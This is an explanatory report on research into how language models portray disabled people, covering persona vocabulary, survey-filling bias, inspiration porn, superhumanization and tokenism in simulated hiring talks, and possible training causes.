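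### Disabled personas beside disabled Reddit users

The comparison with Reddit gives stronger evidence about work. The words that distinguished disabled Reddit users from the models' disabled personas included "job" (10.22), "pain" (9.11), "school" (8.76), "work" (7.38), "doctor" (6.92), "college" (6.89), "money" (6.04), "insurance" (4.06), "boss" (2.93), "rent" (2.87) and "fired" (2.03). They also included "ssdi" (3.43) and "ssi" (3.14), the abbreviations of two US benefit programmes. Reddit users also wrote more about the people in their lives, using words such as "parents" (7.15), "husband" (3.36), "dating" (3.03) and "sex" (2.87).

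The personas' distinctive words included "share" (19.06), "community" (17.06), "inclusion" (10.7) and "journey" (10.39). The list also has "introduce" (13.35), which repeats the prompt, and "alex" (14.24), a name the models evidently gave their personas repeatedly.

In the main tables, 81% of the emotions linked to the personas' words were positive, compared with 31% for the Reddit users' words, which fits the difference in tone.

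The choice of forums affects topics as well as tone. The high scores of "anyone" (6.55) and "advice" (4.5) suggest requests for help, and people have more reason to ask for advice about a difficult boss than a pleasant one. The list therefore doesn't show how much of disabled people's lives is about work, but it does show that they bring up work even in forums devoted to disability, where one might expect it to come up least.

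The two comparisons agree about work and disagree about leisure. The table shows which set used each word more.

| Word | Disabled and generic personas | Disabled personas and Reddit users |
|---|---|---|
| work | generic personas (3.65) | Reddit users (7.38) |
| career | generic personas (2.32) | Reddit users (2.40) |
| baking | generic personas (4.14) | disabled personas (2.96) |
| cooking | generic personas (3.97) | disabled personas (2.72) |
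| yoga | generic personas (3.27) | disabled personas (3.69) |
| adventure | generic personas (3.23) | disabled personas (3.41) |
| hobby | generic personas (2.01) | disabled personas (2.98) |

Disabled personas wrote less about work than either the generic personas or the Reddit users. They wrote less about pastimes than the generic personas but more than the Reddit users, and "painting" (3.94) and "pottery" (3.12) are also associated with them in the full list. Disabled personas still had hobbies, though fewer of them or with less space in the post, so "erasure" is too strong a word for the models' treatment of leisure.

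This doesn't mean that disabled people have few hobbies, because the Reddit sample left out hobby forums.

### Could lower employment explain the silence about work?

Disabled people are less likely to have a job, so one might object that the models merely reflect this. The table shows the share of people in the United States who had a job in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *People with a Disability* (2026).

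| Age | With a disability | Without a disability |
|---|---|---|
| 16 and over | 22.8% | 65.2% |
| 16 to 64 | 38.1% | 74.8% |
| 25 to 34 | 51.4% | 81.8% |
| 65 and over | 7.8% | 22.8% |

The top row overstates the gap for people of working age, because half of all disabled people are 65 or older and many have retired. For a persona in its late twenties, the better guide is the third row, where a disabled person is slightly more likely than not to have a job.

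The share of disabled people with a job rose from 17.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *22.7 percent of people with a disability were employed in 2024* (2025). A model trained on older text might not reflect this increase.

If a third of people with jobs mentioned them when introducing themselves, about 27 of every 100 nondisabled people aged 25 to 34 would mention a job, compared with about 17 of every 100 disabled people in that age group. A model that mirrored these employment rates would mention work less often in posts by disabled personas, but still regularly.

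The z-scores can't rule out a model of this kind, which strengthens the objection. If each of those posts used the word "work" once, and all posts were equally long, two sets of 1,080 posts would give "work" a z-score of about 5. The actual score was 3.65, so the comparison with generic personas is compatible with a model that only reproduces the employment gap.

The Reddit posts count against this objection. People without a job still write about looking for one, losing one, wondering whether they could manage one, or applying for benefits because they can't. "Unemployed" (2.52), "quit" (3.82) and "applying" (2.87) all distinguish the Reddit users from the personas. If a model accurately reflected disabled people's lower employment, its disabled personas would mention work at least as often as other people do, and would write more about job applications and benefit forms. Lower employment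 can explain why fewer disabled personas describe a good day at the office, but not why they seldom mention work at all.

About 8 million disabled Americans had jobs in 2025. Of these, 37.5% worked in management, professional and related occupations, compared with 43.9% of workers without disabilities. Disabled workers were more likely to work part time (about 30% against 17%) and to be self-employed (9.1% against 5.9%). A realistic set of personas would include an accountant, a cashier and someone who runs a small business three days a week, as well as people who are retired or too ill to work.

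Employment rates are not directly related to leisure either. A deaf person can hike as easily as anyone else, and people without a job often have more time for baking. Some impairments do make hiking difficult or impossible, and being out of work can leave a person with less money for festivals.

### When a form asks about work

A model that can avoid the subject of work when it chooses its own topics has to address it when a survey asks. In *Mining Impersonification Bias in LLMs via Survey Filling*, Bombieri and Rospocher (2025) told four models to act as a person living in the United States and answer 13 multiple-choice questions about themselves. The questions came from the US Census Bureau and two polling organisations, and covered topics including age, education, work, income and satisfaction with life. The models were GPT-4o-mini from 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 from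 2025. Each filled in the survey 200 times as a generic person and 200 times as "a person with a disability". The researchers also tested five other groups defined by ethnicity or sex, including white people.

The generic people were very similar. The most common was a white person in their early thirties, born in the United States, with a university degree, a full-time job at a private company and a life satisfaction of 7 or 8 out of 10. Gemma 3 produced only seven different questionnaires in 200 attempts, and GPT-4o-mini only ten.

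The disabled personas were older, less educated and less satisfied with their lives. They earned much less and often worked fewer hours or not at all. Gemma 3 gave them an average life satisfaction of 4.3, compared with 7.4 for its generic personas and 5.96 in a real US survey. Disabled personas differed from generic ones on more questions than any other group tested.

Part of this reflects real disadvantage. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that about 24% of disabled people aged 25 and over have a bachelor's degree, compared with 42% of people without disabilities. The models' personas showed a gap in the same direction, but both groups were more educated than their real counterparts. Three of the four models gave every generic persona a degree. The disabled personas most often had some college education or a two-year associate degree, whereas the most common level among disabled Americans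 is a high school diploma, at about 34%.

Other answers can't reflect reality. Women make up 51% of disabled people in the census data, but every disabled person that GPT-4o-mini, Gemini and Gemma produced was a woman, as were 86% of OLMo's. None of the models produced a disabled person aged 75 or over, although almost a quarter of disabled Americans are that old. Disabled people were also the only group that included anyone divorced. Bombieri and Rospocher note that some research has found more divorce in households affected by disability, but that findings vary and often have to do with money and a lack of support.

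The answers about sex show how a model can start from a true statistic and still misrepresent a group. A slight majority of disabled people are women, and the models turned this into a rule. Most disabled adults don't have a job, and a model that handled employment the same way would portray none of them as working. The survey answers don't go that far, since many of the disabled people in them had jobs.

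Both studies tested GPT-4o-mini. Nearly all the posts it wrote as disabled personas were positive, but in the survey it gave disabled people lower numerical scores for life satisfaction than generic people. Positive posts therefore don't show that a model will associate disability with a good life in other tasks.

None of the 800 generic questionnaires came from a disabled person, though about 100 would have if the answers had matched the US population. This absence supports using generic personas as the nondisabled comparison in such studies. It is also a clearer case of erasure than the missing hobbies. Disabled people appeared in the answers almost only when a prompt asked for them. The main exception was OLMo 2, which sometimes gave a disability to a person the prompt described as African American.

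## Praise that works as a stereotype: inspiration, exceptional ability and token value

In Bombieri and colleagues' study, the words that distinguished the models' disabled personas included "proud" and "strength", which most people would take as compliments. A compliment becomes a stereotype when the speaker would give it to anyone in the group without knowing what the person has done. Disabled activists and scholars have named several such compliments, and researchers have since counted how often language models produce them.

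### Inspiration porn

Stella Young, an Australian comedian and journalist who used a wheelchair, brought the term "inspiration porn" to a wide audience in a 2012 column for the broadcaster ABC. In her 2014 talk *I'm not your inspiration, thank you very much*, Young describes typical examples, such as a picture of a girl with no hands drawing with a pencil in her mouth or a child running on carbon-fibre legs. Other pictures carry slogans such as "Your excuse is invalid". She chose the word "porn" because the pictures objectify one group of people for the benefit of another. A nondisabled viewer looks at the girl, who is only drawing a picture, concludes that their own life could be worse, and feels motivated.

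Young had met this attitude long before she was well known. When she was 15, someone in her town wanted to nominate her for a community achievement award, and her parents objected that she "hasn't actually achieved anything". She got good marks, worked in her mother's hairdressing salon and watched a lot of television. Years later, she was 20 minutes into teaching a class about defamation law when a boy asked when she would start her speech. He had never had a teacher who used a wheelchair, and the wheelchair users who had visited his school had all been motivational speakers.

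She objects that this kind of praise depends on low expectations. People congratulate an adult for getting up in the morning only if they expected it to be too hard for that person. She adds that disabled people do overcome things, but mostly the barriers around them rather than their own bodies.

Jan Grue, a Norwegian disability scholar, defined inspiration porn more narrowly in *The problem with inspiration porn* (2016). In his definition, it presents disability as a bodily deficit in one person, who can and must overcome it through physical prowess. Phutane and colleagues, who looked for inspiration porn in text written by language models, use a broader definition that covers any passage presenting someone as admirable or inspiring because of an identity rather than their qualifications.

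The definition researchers choose changes what they count. Suppose a model writes a post in which a man with depression says his illness taught him how resilient the human spirit is. The post falls outside Grue's definition because it contains no physical feat, but it could meet the broader one. Young's definition also depends on the audience. If the man posts the same words in a forum for people with depression, nobody is using him to feel better about not being depressed.

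### Supercrips, superhumans and tokens

A supercrip is a stock character who triumphs over a disability. The name comes from "crip", short for "cripple", a slur that some disabled people have reclaimed. The triumph may be a real feat, such as climbing Everest, or something ordinary that the storyteller treats as a feat, such as holding down a job. Some supercrips have superpowers, such as the comic-book hero Daredevil, a blind lawyer whose other senses are so sharp that he can fight criminals on rooftops.

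Superhumanization means ascribing extraordinary ability or resilience to someone because of a marginalised identity, such as assuming that a blind colleague must have wonderful hearing. Scholars of race also use the term for white people's beliefs about Black people. Such assumptions are flattering, but they can raise the standard that someone has to meet. If a manager believes that autistic programmers never make mistakes, an autistic programmer who makes the usual number will seem disappointing.

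Tokenism means valuing someone mainly as a representative of a group rather than for their skills or qualifications. Colleagues may warmly welcome a person hired as a token and want her in their brochures, but seldom ask what she thinks.

The table shows how each kind of praise might sound if parents and colleagues were talking about the same blind history teacher.

| Kind of praise | What the speaker bases it on | Example |
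|---|---|---|
| Deserved praise | something she has done | "Half her class went on to study history." |
| Inspiration porn | her disability, together with an ordinary act | "She gets here by bus every day. What's my excuse?" |
| Superhumanization | an ability assumed from her disability | "She's blind, so she must have an incredible memory." |
| Tokenism | what her presence does for the school | "She'll be perfect for our diversity page." |

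A single remark can belong in several rows. "Her incredible memory will inspire the children" is both superhumanization and inspiration porn.

### Deserved praise and some hard cases

When Young tells the story of the award, she suggests asking whether what a person did would still count as an achievement if they were not disabled. This test works well in her own case, because a nondisabled teenager would not get an award for watching television.

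The test needs care when applied to someone like a Paralympic champion. Suppose a swimmer with one arm wins a final. Her time may be unremarkable if her disability is ignored, so the test would deny her credit. It is fairer to compare her with people who face similar conditions, which is why the Paralympics group athletes by impairment. She has trained for years and beaten the best swimmers in her class. A commentator who discusses her start and pacing is praising her swimming, while one who says only that she puts the rest of us to shame is making a remark that doesn't depend on how she swam.

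Channel 4's Paralympics advertisements are harder to classify. The British broadcaster used the slogan "Meet the Superhumans" for London 2012 and "We're the Superhumans" for Rio 2016. Elite athletes have exceptional abilities, and a broadcaster might call an Olympic sprinter superhuman too. But the 2016 film also included people who weren't athletes, some of them doing everyday tasks, and calling them superhuman comes close to praising them for getting through an ordinary day. The writer Penny Pepper objected that year in a *Guardian* article, *Turning Paralympians into "superhumans" is no help to disabled people*. The advertisements gave athletes deserved praise, but viewers could easily extend the label to disabled people in general.

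Some disabled people call themselves inspiring. In Albrecht and Devlieger's interviews, being an inspiration to others was one of the things people associated with a good life. A woman who says this about herself knows what she has done and whom she has helped, and she isn't an object for someone else's use. Young also says that other disabled people inspire her, and gives practical examples, such as a person who picks things up with barbecue tongs and another who charges a phone from a wheelchair battery. A model that writes "I'm an inspiration" as a disabled persona has no such experience. It may have learned the phrase from disabled people or from people who admire them, and a reader can't tell which from the sentence.

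Even praise for an ordinary errand can be deserved. When a mobility instructor congratulates a man on buying milk a month after he lost his sight, the instructor knows how hard the trip was for him, and it may be the first time he has crossed the road alone since then. A stranger who congratulates a blind man on the same errand is guessing that it was hard, and evidently expected him to fail.

To judge any of these compliments, a reader has to know something about the person. Text from a language model usually describes someone who doesn't exist, so in a single text a researcher can check only whether it gives a reason for the praise other than the disability. Researchers can also compare many texts to see who receives which compliments.

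### Who gets called resilient

Cheng and colleagues, whose word-comparison method Bombieri and colleagues later applied to disability, also showed that models use some compliments more for some groups than for others. The words "resilient" and "resilience" appeared mainly in the models' personas of Black women and other women of colour, while in many other groups fewer than one persona in ten contained them. The prompts contained only a request for a description of, for example, "an Asian woman", with no mention of hardship.

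A sentiment score would not have revealed this, because the personas averaged 0.83 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for GPT-3.5 on VADER's scale from -1 to +1.

The pattern also appeared in fiction. Cheng and colleagues generated 30 stories for each of 15 combinations of race and gender. Apart from words naming the group, the only distinctive words in stories about the default groups were neutral ones such as "town" and "shop". Stories about the marked groups, especially women of colour, featured "determined", "dreams" and "worked hard".

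Cheng and colleagues argue that this praise does harm because it treats hardship as normal. Calling someone resilient implies that something has been hard for them. If a whole group is described as resilient by nature, the hardship starts to look like part of who they are, and there seems to be less reason to remove it. Cheng and colleagues cite research that links the ideal of the "Strong Black Woman" with psychological distress and poor health. That research concerns women who live with the expectation that they be strong, so it doesn't show how reading a model's stories affects people.

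Compliments that contradict an old stereotype can cause a similar problem. In GPT-3.5's output, "independent" was a distinctive word only for women, and "leader" and "powerful" only for Black personas. Cheng and colleagues explain this with the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that people expect a speaker to mention what is relevant. If a teacher writes "Tom was honest this week" in a school report, his parents will wonder whether he was dishonest in other weeks. Similarly, if a model calls only its female characters independent, readers may infer that independence is unusual in women.

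Their texts date from late 2022 and May 2023 and concern only race and gender. The evidence that models use the same vocabulary for disabled people comes from Bombieri and colleagues and is weaker. "Strength" was distinctive of their disabled personas but scored much lower than "inclusion".

### Compliments in hiring conversations

Word counts can show that "strength" is common in a set of texts, but not what the writer is praising. Phutane and colleagues therefore had whole conversations labelled. They told six models from 2024 and 2025 to act as a recruitment tool and present their thinking about a job applicant as a discussion between two hiring managers. Each model then had to estimate how likely the applicant was to succeed.

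Every applicant was 35 and had five years' experience as either a school teacher or a software developer. The profiles differed in the identities they listed. Most named a disability (blindness, cerebral palsy or autism), and many added a gender, a nationality or, for jobs in India, a caste. The castes were Brahmin, historically associated with authority, and Dalit, long confined to stigmatised work. Running each of the 47 profiles five times for each job on each of six models produced 2,820 conversations.

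They then checked each conversation for eight harms:

- **One-size-fits-all ableism** assumes that everyone with a disability has the same traits or needs.
- **Infantilization** questions the applicant's competence or independence because of the disability.
- **Technoableism** treats technology as a way to fix or make up for the disability.
- **Anticipated ableism** raises other people's possible prejudice, such as that of parents or clients, as a concern.
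- **Ability saviorism** assumes that the applicant needs help and offers it without any sign that they want it.
- **Inspiration porn** presents the applicant as inspiring because of an identity.
- **Superhumanization** ascribes extraordinary skill or resilience to the applicant because of an identity.
- **Tokenism** values the applicant mainly for advancing diversity.

Stereotypes of inspiration, exceptional ability and token value are complimentary, and they can apply to identities other than disability. One-size-fits-all ableism can be complimentary too. For example, a manager written by OLMo 2 said that blindness would make a candidate more careful and attentive to detail.

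At least one of the eight harms appeared in 99.7% of the conversations about disabled applicants, compared with 43.3% of those about an applicant with no disability or other stated identity. The team reports that inspiration porn, tokenism and anticipated ableism increased most, by a factor of 40 to 58. The table shows how often the harms occurred in each model's conversations.

| Model | Five disability-specific harms (average) | Inspiration porn | Superhumanization | Tokenism |
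|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68% | 41% | 76% | 69% |
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 65% | 73% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 86% | 45% | 66% | 50% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 91% | 51% | 60% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 92% | 46% | 70% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 30% | 51% | 41% |

Llama, a small open model, gave the fewest compliments and had the highest average for the other harms. GPT-4.1 produced the most inspiration porn and tokenism. Its average for the disability-specific harms was lower than most other models' but still 79%, so its responses combined flattery with condescension.

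The type of praise depended on the applicant's disability and the job. Autistic applicants received more superhumanization than the others. A manager written by a Gemini 2.5 model listed focus and pattern recognition as strengths of autistic people and then suggested, "We could be looking at someone who writes bug-free code." Blind applicants and those with cerebral palsy received more inspiration porn than autistic ones. Applicants for teaching jobs also received considerably more of it than applicants for software development jobs, perhaps because teachers are expected to inspire children. In one GPT-4.1 conversation, a manager thought that a disabled applicant's background "could be inspiring for students".

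Praise of this kind also became more common when a disabled applicant belonged to another marginalised group. The three complimentary harms rose by 10% to 51% on average when the profile also described the applicant as a woman, transgender or Dalit, but by only 6% when it added "man" or "Brahmin". Giving the model more identities to comment on can't fully explain the larger increases, because "Brahmin" adds an identity just as "Dalit" does.

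### How far to trust the percentages

The comparison group was small, with only 60 conversations about a single profile that listed the applicant's disability as "none". In 26 of them, at least one harm was labeled, often because the word "none" led a manager to remark that the applicant would save the employer the cost of accommodations. The team also generated 240 conversations about applicants with a nationality or caste but no disability, which would have made a larger comparison group.

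The factors of 40 to 58 depend on very few cases. For anticipated ableism, the figures fit a rise from one conversation in 60 (1.7%) to 68%. For tokenism, one case in the comparison group would put the rate for disabled applicants at about 99%, which is too high for the further 51% rise that Phutane and colleagues report when the profile added a marginalised gender and caste. The same reasoning applies to inspiration porn, so the comparison group probably contained no cases of either, and the team must have replaced zero with a small number to divide by. If that number was 1%, about 58% of the conversations about applicants with a disability and no other stated identity contained tokenism, and 45% contained inspiration porn. A rise from none in 60 to around half is still large, and these percentages describe it better than a factor of 58 does.

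Another language model, OpenAI's GPT-5 chat model, labelled 2,655 of the conversations, and the researchers labelled the other 165. Four experts with disabilities first helped to refine the definitions. Three of the researchers then labelled 60 conversations in three rounds, discussing their disagreements after each round. Their agreement rose from 0.37 to 0.71, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. In a final check of GPT-5 on 60 conversations, its labels matched the researchers' 90% of the time for inspiration porn, 85% for tokenism and 78% for superhumanization.

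This is respectable agreement, but both the people and the model were following a broad rule. The instructions told the labelling model to mark a harm as present "in any form", including subtle hints, even if one manager raised it and the other argued against it. If the first manager wonders whether a blind man can supervise a classroom and the second replies that he has done it for five years, the conversation still counts as infantilization. The rule also fits poorly with the definition of tokenism, which requires that diversity be the main reason for valuing the applicant. A conversation might get that label even if a manager discusses the applicant's teaching at length before mentioning diversity.

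The task encouraged such remarks. Phutane and colleagues asked for an "elaborate back-and-forth discussion" but gave only one line about the applicant's experience, so the managers had little to discuss except the identities. An argument between two people also needs someone to raise doubts. The team chose this format to reveal a model's assumptions, and it probably does, but it may exaggerate how often those assumptions would appear in ordinary use.

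Some of the marked behaviour might be good practice. An employer who offers a blind developer a screen reader on the first day may be making an unfounded assumption, or may be sparing him an awkward request. The definition of ability saviorism depends on whether the applicant has expressed a need, but a fictional applicant who never speaks can't express one.

Several of the disability-specific harms were also close to their maximum. When nearly every conversation about a disabled applicant contains a harm, the measure can't be used to tell whether women or Dalit applicants fare worse, or whether one conversation is much worse than another. According to the article's text, every Llama conversation contained infantilization, but its table puts the figure at 85%. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the overall pattern.

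### Praise and doubt together

Suppose the two managers are discussing a blind teacher. One says his presence in the classroom would send the pupils a wonderful message about perseverance. The other agrees, but asks how he would know if someone at the back were on their phone. They have called him an inspiration and questioned whether he can do the job without asking how his last five years of teaching went.

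This example is invented, but such mixtures were common in Phutane and colleagues' data. Of DeepSeek-V3's conversations, 88% contained infantilization and 82% contained tokenism. These shares add up to 170%, so at least 70% of the conversations contained both. For GPT-4.1, the same calculation gives at least 43%. Because the labelling rule was generous, one manager may have expressed the doubt and the other the praise, and the doubt may not have come last.

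In a GPT-4.1 conversation the article quotes, a manager considers Kiran, a transgender Dalit applicant with cerebral palsy. The manager calls this combination of identities significant for the organisation's diversity, then predicts that parents will resist. The manager's doubt is about the parents' prejudice, not Kiran's competence, but both remarks concern what other people will think of Kiran rather than teaching.

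Other compliments imply doubt about disabled people's ability. Another GPT-4.1 manager said of disabled applicants that "with the right tools, they can be just as productive as anyone else". This is friendly and, for many people, true, but it makes the applicants' ability conditional on equipment, when nobody would say that a sighted developer could be productive with the right monitor.

Praise and doubt can easily occur together when both come from low expectations. A manager who finds it inspiring that a blind man teaches at all must think teaching is very difficult for him, and it is then natural to wonder whether the man can do the job. This explanation fits inspiration porn better than it fits superhumanization, which involves expecting too much of someone, such as bug-free code from an autistic developer.

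### Stories about people with intellectual disabilities

Friendly text and low expectations also appeared together in short stories written by language models. For *Identifying Implicit Bias in LLM-based Chat AI Toward People with Intellectual Disabilities*, Coffey, Krahn and colleagues (2026) had five models write 25,000 stories about everyday situations. These included crossing a street, playing a sport, going to a store and working at a job, according to Disability Scoop's *AI Has Ideas About Intellectual Disabilities. It's Not Always Accurate* (2026). Half the stories were about people with intellectual disabilities and half about people with no stated diagnosis.

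Special Olympics' *Is AI Fair?* (2026) announces a study of five language models, led by the sports organisation with Oregon State University. The models more often portrayed people with intellectual disabilities as a source of inspiration. Their stories also gave these characters more supervision, less independence and less say in decisions, and tended to make them younger even when the prompt mentioned no age. Some stories showed hesitation about including the person at all. The announcement reports that these patterns held for all five models.

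The inspirational portrayals are especially telling because their settings are everyday ones. A hiring manager might have some reason to admire an applicant's career, but a storyteller has little reason to admire a trip to the store unless they assume the trip is hard. Special Olympics likewise says the inspirational theme suggests that people with intellectual disabilities aren't already doing these things. Young makes a very similar complaint about praise for getting out of bed.

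The announcement says that stories about people with intellectual disabilities were in some cases over 100 times more likely to have a paternalistic tone, but it doesn't give the underlying rates, so the size of the differences is unclear. If one in 2,500 ordinary stories sounded paternalistic, for example, a rate 100 times higher would be only 4%, and 96% of the stories about people with intellectual disabilities would not have that tone. The true rate could also be far higher.

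GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023, was one of the five writers and also judged all the stories. A model that associates intellectual disability with dependence may read dependence into a story. For example, if a friend holds the door for a character, the model might label this supervision when the text mentions a disability and courtesy when it doesn't. Hiding the diagnosis from the judge, or having people label a sample, would show how much this association affects the judgments.

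Some of the support in the stories may also be realistic. People with intellectual disabilities have difficulty with learning, reasoning and some everyday skills, and many receive help, though the amount varies widely. Renee Manfredi, an athlete from Hawaii, told Special Olympics, "Yes, I may need more support, but I am also more than that." A story in which a support worker helps someone to budget is not a stereotype in itself, but the stories form one when nearly every character has a support worker and no character makes a decision. The shift in age is harder to defend, because people with intellectual disabilities grow up and grow old like everyone else, and Special Olympics has athletes aged from 8 to 80.

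The models may have learned the stories' mixture of admiration and reluctance from human writing. Wu, Wang and colleagues reviewed earlier research for their study of Down syndrome personas, and it found a similar mixture in people's attitudes to children with the condition.

### When the person already has achievements

The stories and hiring conversations gave the models little or no information about what the person had achieved. Two earlier studies gave models more of this information, and the models still put too much weight on the disability.

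In Wu and Ebling's 2024 experiment, models added a disability to existing biographies, which makes it easier to see what the disability changed. The models tended to highlight the disability, so a biography of an architect might become one about a person who became an architect despite being deaf.

In *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, Glazko and colleagues (2024) tested whether real accomplishments would help an applicant. According to the magazine Amplitude, the lead author made versions of their own résumé that were identical except for added items related to disability, such as a "Tom Wilson Disability Leadership Award". ChatGPT-4 then ranked the versions for an actual job opening.

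ChatGPT-4 tended to mark applicants down for items such as a disability leadership award, even though the award is evidence of leadership and should have improved their chances. Instructing the model to avoid ableism reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

Unlike the résumé experiment, the study by Phutane and colleagues did not measure a decision. Their models ended each conversation with an estimate of the applicant's chances, but the team analysed the managers' remarks rather than these estimates. The results therefore don't show whether applicants the managers call inspiring are more or less likely to get the job.

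## Why models write about disability this way

Models write cheerfully as almost anyone, so an explanation of these portrayals also has to cover why a blind persona writes about accessibility while a generic one goes hiking, why hardship so reliably leads to growth, and why the personas are so alike. Researchers have suggested several causes, and more than one may contribute.

| Possible cause | What one would expect to find |
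|---|---|
| Nondisabled people write much of the text that names a disability | Disabled personas sound more like nondisabled people imagining a disability than like disabled people |
| Training rewards likely text | Personas of every group vary less than real people do |
| Later training favours pleasant, inoffensive answers | The cheer appears or grows during that later training |
| The prompt makes disability the subject | Other labels, such as "a nurse", have a similar effect, which shrinks when the label is one detail among many |

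### Text written by other people

A language model learns from text that rarely identifies its author. If a blind woman reviews a toaster online, she has little reason to say that she is blind, so the model can't learn from her review how blind people write. Text that contains the word "blind" may come from a journalist, a relative or a novelist. A model told to write as a blind person may imitate what other people write about blindness.

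Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, tested this idea by comparing models' answers with those of 3,200 people in the United States, 200 for each of 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. In each group of 200, 100 people had the identity and answered as themselves, while 100 people without it answered as they thought someone with that identity would.

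In mid-2023, GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored answered the same questions. The team removed words that named the identity, then used six measures to see whether each model's answers were closer to the self-descriptions or to the imitations. Some measures compared wording, some meaning, and some positions on a five-point scale, such as how hard the writer's life sounded.

When the question was what life is like in American society, the persona with impaired vision was significantly closer to the imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons (six measures for each of four models). If the models had favoured neither set, chance would produce at most about one such result. On two political questions, about immigration and climate change, the persona was also closer to the imitations in 27 of 48 comparisons. The measures overlap, so these results are not independent of one another.

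A model's imitation of a blind person can resemble a sighted person's guess at what blindness would change. Answering a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 began, "I may perceive issues like immigration a bit differently", and explained that it couldn't fully see the images of crowds at the border. Another answer mentioned being unable to read statistics. Blind people read statistics with screen readers and braille, and few sighted Americans formed their views on immigration by looking at the border.

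The effect extended beyond marginalised groups. On the question about life in America, white personas were closer to the imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons. Wang and colleagues suggest that white people seldom mention being white, so people of other races write much of the text that does mention it. The team did not single out people with ADHD, the other disabled group in the study.

The evidence on impaired vision is weaker because the category included low vision and colour blindness as well as blindness. Colour blindness is much more common than blindness, so many of the people who described their own lives may have had a mild impairment, while those who imagined one probably thought of blindness. This mismatch could explain part of the gap. The two groups' answers were also often similar, and in those cases it means little that a model's answer was closer to one group's.

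Safety training is probably not the source of this pattern. Wizard Vicuna Uncensored was trained on examples without moralising answers, and its persona with impaired vision also resembled the imitations. *Aligning to What?* (2025) gives another reason to look at the original training text. It found that models had a hidden bias against speakers of African American English after the first stage of training, and that later training on human preferences barely changed it. If associations with disability also persist through later training, they could explain the sadder words in the disabled personas' posts, which Bombieri and colleagues attribute to text from the web.

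But outsiders write about disability with pity as well as admiration. Their influence could explain why the personas dwell on disability, but not why nearly all the posts were positive.

### Why the personas are so alike

Wang and colleagues also found that the models' answers varied less than people's for almost every group, including people without disabilities. Across 100 answers to the same question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three of the five points on the scale. They attribute this to training that rewards the most likely text.

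Suppose ten blind people introduce themselves online. Four write about accessibility, three about work, two about family and one about music. A program that guesses each person's topic does best by always guessing accessibility, which is right 40% of the time. If it guessed each topic as often as people wrote about it, it would be right only 30% of the time (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²). Rewarding correct guesses therefore favors a program that never guesses work, family or music, the topics six of the ten people chose.

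The usual training score instead takes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what the person actually wrote, then averages the results. Lower scores are better. A model that gives the four topics their true probabilities scores 1.28. One that gives accessibility 97% and the others 1% each scores 2.78, because it does very badly whenever someone writes about work. A model that learns to predict text well should therefore preserve the variety.

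Training on human preferences can reduce the variety in what a model writes about disabled people. Suppose a model writes social media posts in the voice of a disabled person, and 40% are about accessibility and 10% are about music. If raters like the accessibility posts, and training makes these five times as likely relative to the others, their share rises to 77% and the share about music falls to 4%.

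An experiment on fiction supports this account. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the openings of 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker* to successive versions of OLMo 32B, an open model. The base version was trained only to predict text, while later versions were also trained on example answers, preferences between answers and tasks with checkable results. The table compares the versions' continuations with the original ones.

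| | Human authors | Base version | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in style between stories (human = 1) | 1 | 6.03 | 0.52 |
| Sentences expressing conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Sentences expressing surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | 45% |

The base version varied more than the human authors did, although some of this variety was instability. Most of the narrowing happened in later training. After preference training, five continuations of the same opening varied only about 40% as much as the base version's. All four models in the 2023 comparison had received some training beyond predicting general text, so that study could not show which stage made them so uniform.

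Users can adjust the variety with a setting called temperature, which changes how strongly a model favours likely words. At a temperature of 1, the model uses the probabilities it learned. In the example of the ten writers, lowering the temperature to 0.5 would raise the share about accessibility to 53% and cut the share about music to 3%. Raising it to 1.4 would change those shares to 36% and 13%.

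A high temperature also makes the wrong words more likely. Wang and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature to 1.4 for personas defined by race and gender. The answers became incoherent, yet they still varied less in meaning than people's answers did. Bombieri and colleagues ran their models at a temperature of 1, so a low temperature didn't cause the sameness they found.

Sameness also leaves open which portrayal wins. The same process could have produced 360 gloomy posts.

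### Does later training add cheer?

Bombieri and colleagues think that preference training and safeguards probably caused the idealisation. If developers treat negative or ambivalent remarks about disability as undesirable, a model may learn to avoid them and write something uplifting instead. The team did not test this explanation, which would require comparing a model before and after such training.

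*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a similar comparison, though not with disabled personas. Developers trained a chat model to give answers that users were likely to mark with a "Love" reaction. The answers became more cheerful and contained more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. This shows that rewarding what people like can make a model's tone more positive.

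Models often write cheerfully about people in general, too. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) reports that personas became more positive as models supplied more of the details, and that words for life's difficulties were notably absent. In *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025), personas used fewer strongly negative words than real respondents did. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) found that model-written conversations were more positive than human ones, except those by OpenAI's o3 on one of two datasets.

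But later training doesn't always make a model's writing more cheerful. In the OLMo experiment, it mostly replaced conflict and surprise with neutral sentences, while warmth and sadness stayed fairly stable after the model had learned from example answers. The loss of conflict could matter more for disabled personas than added cheer, because the disabled Reddit users wrote about bosses and insurance more than the personas did, and those subjects can involve disputes.

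The effect also depends on the developer. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) had base and finished models continue the same replies to impossible number puzzles. From a neutral opening, the base version of Google's Gemma expressed high frustration in 2% of its continuations and the finished version in 6%. The finished versions of Qwen and OLMo never did. The team then gave Gemma further preference training on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated answers. In their wider tests, this cut its highly frustrated responses from 35% to 0.3%, including in conversations unrelated to puzzles. A developer could therefore remove most expressions of an emotion with a few hundred examples, perhaps without intending so broad an effect.

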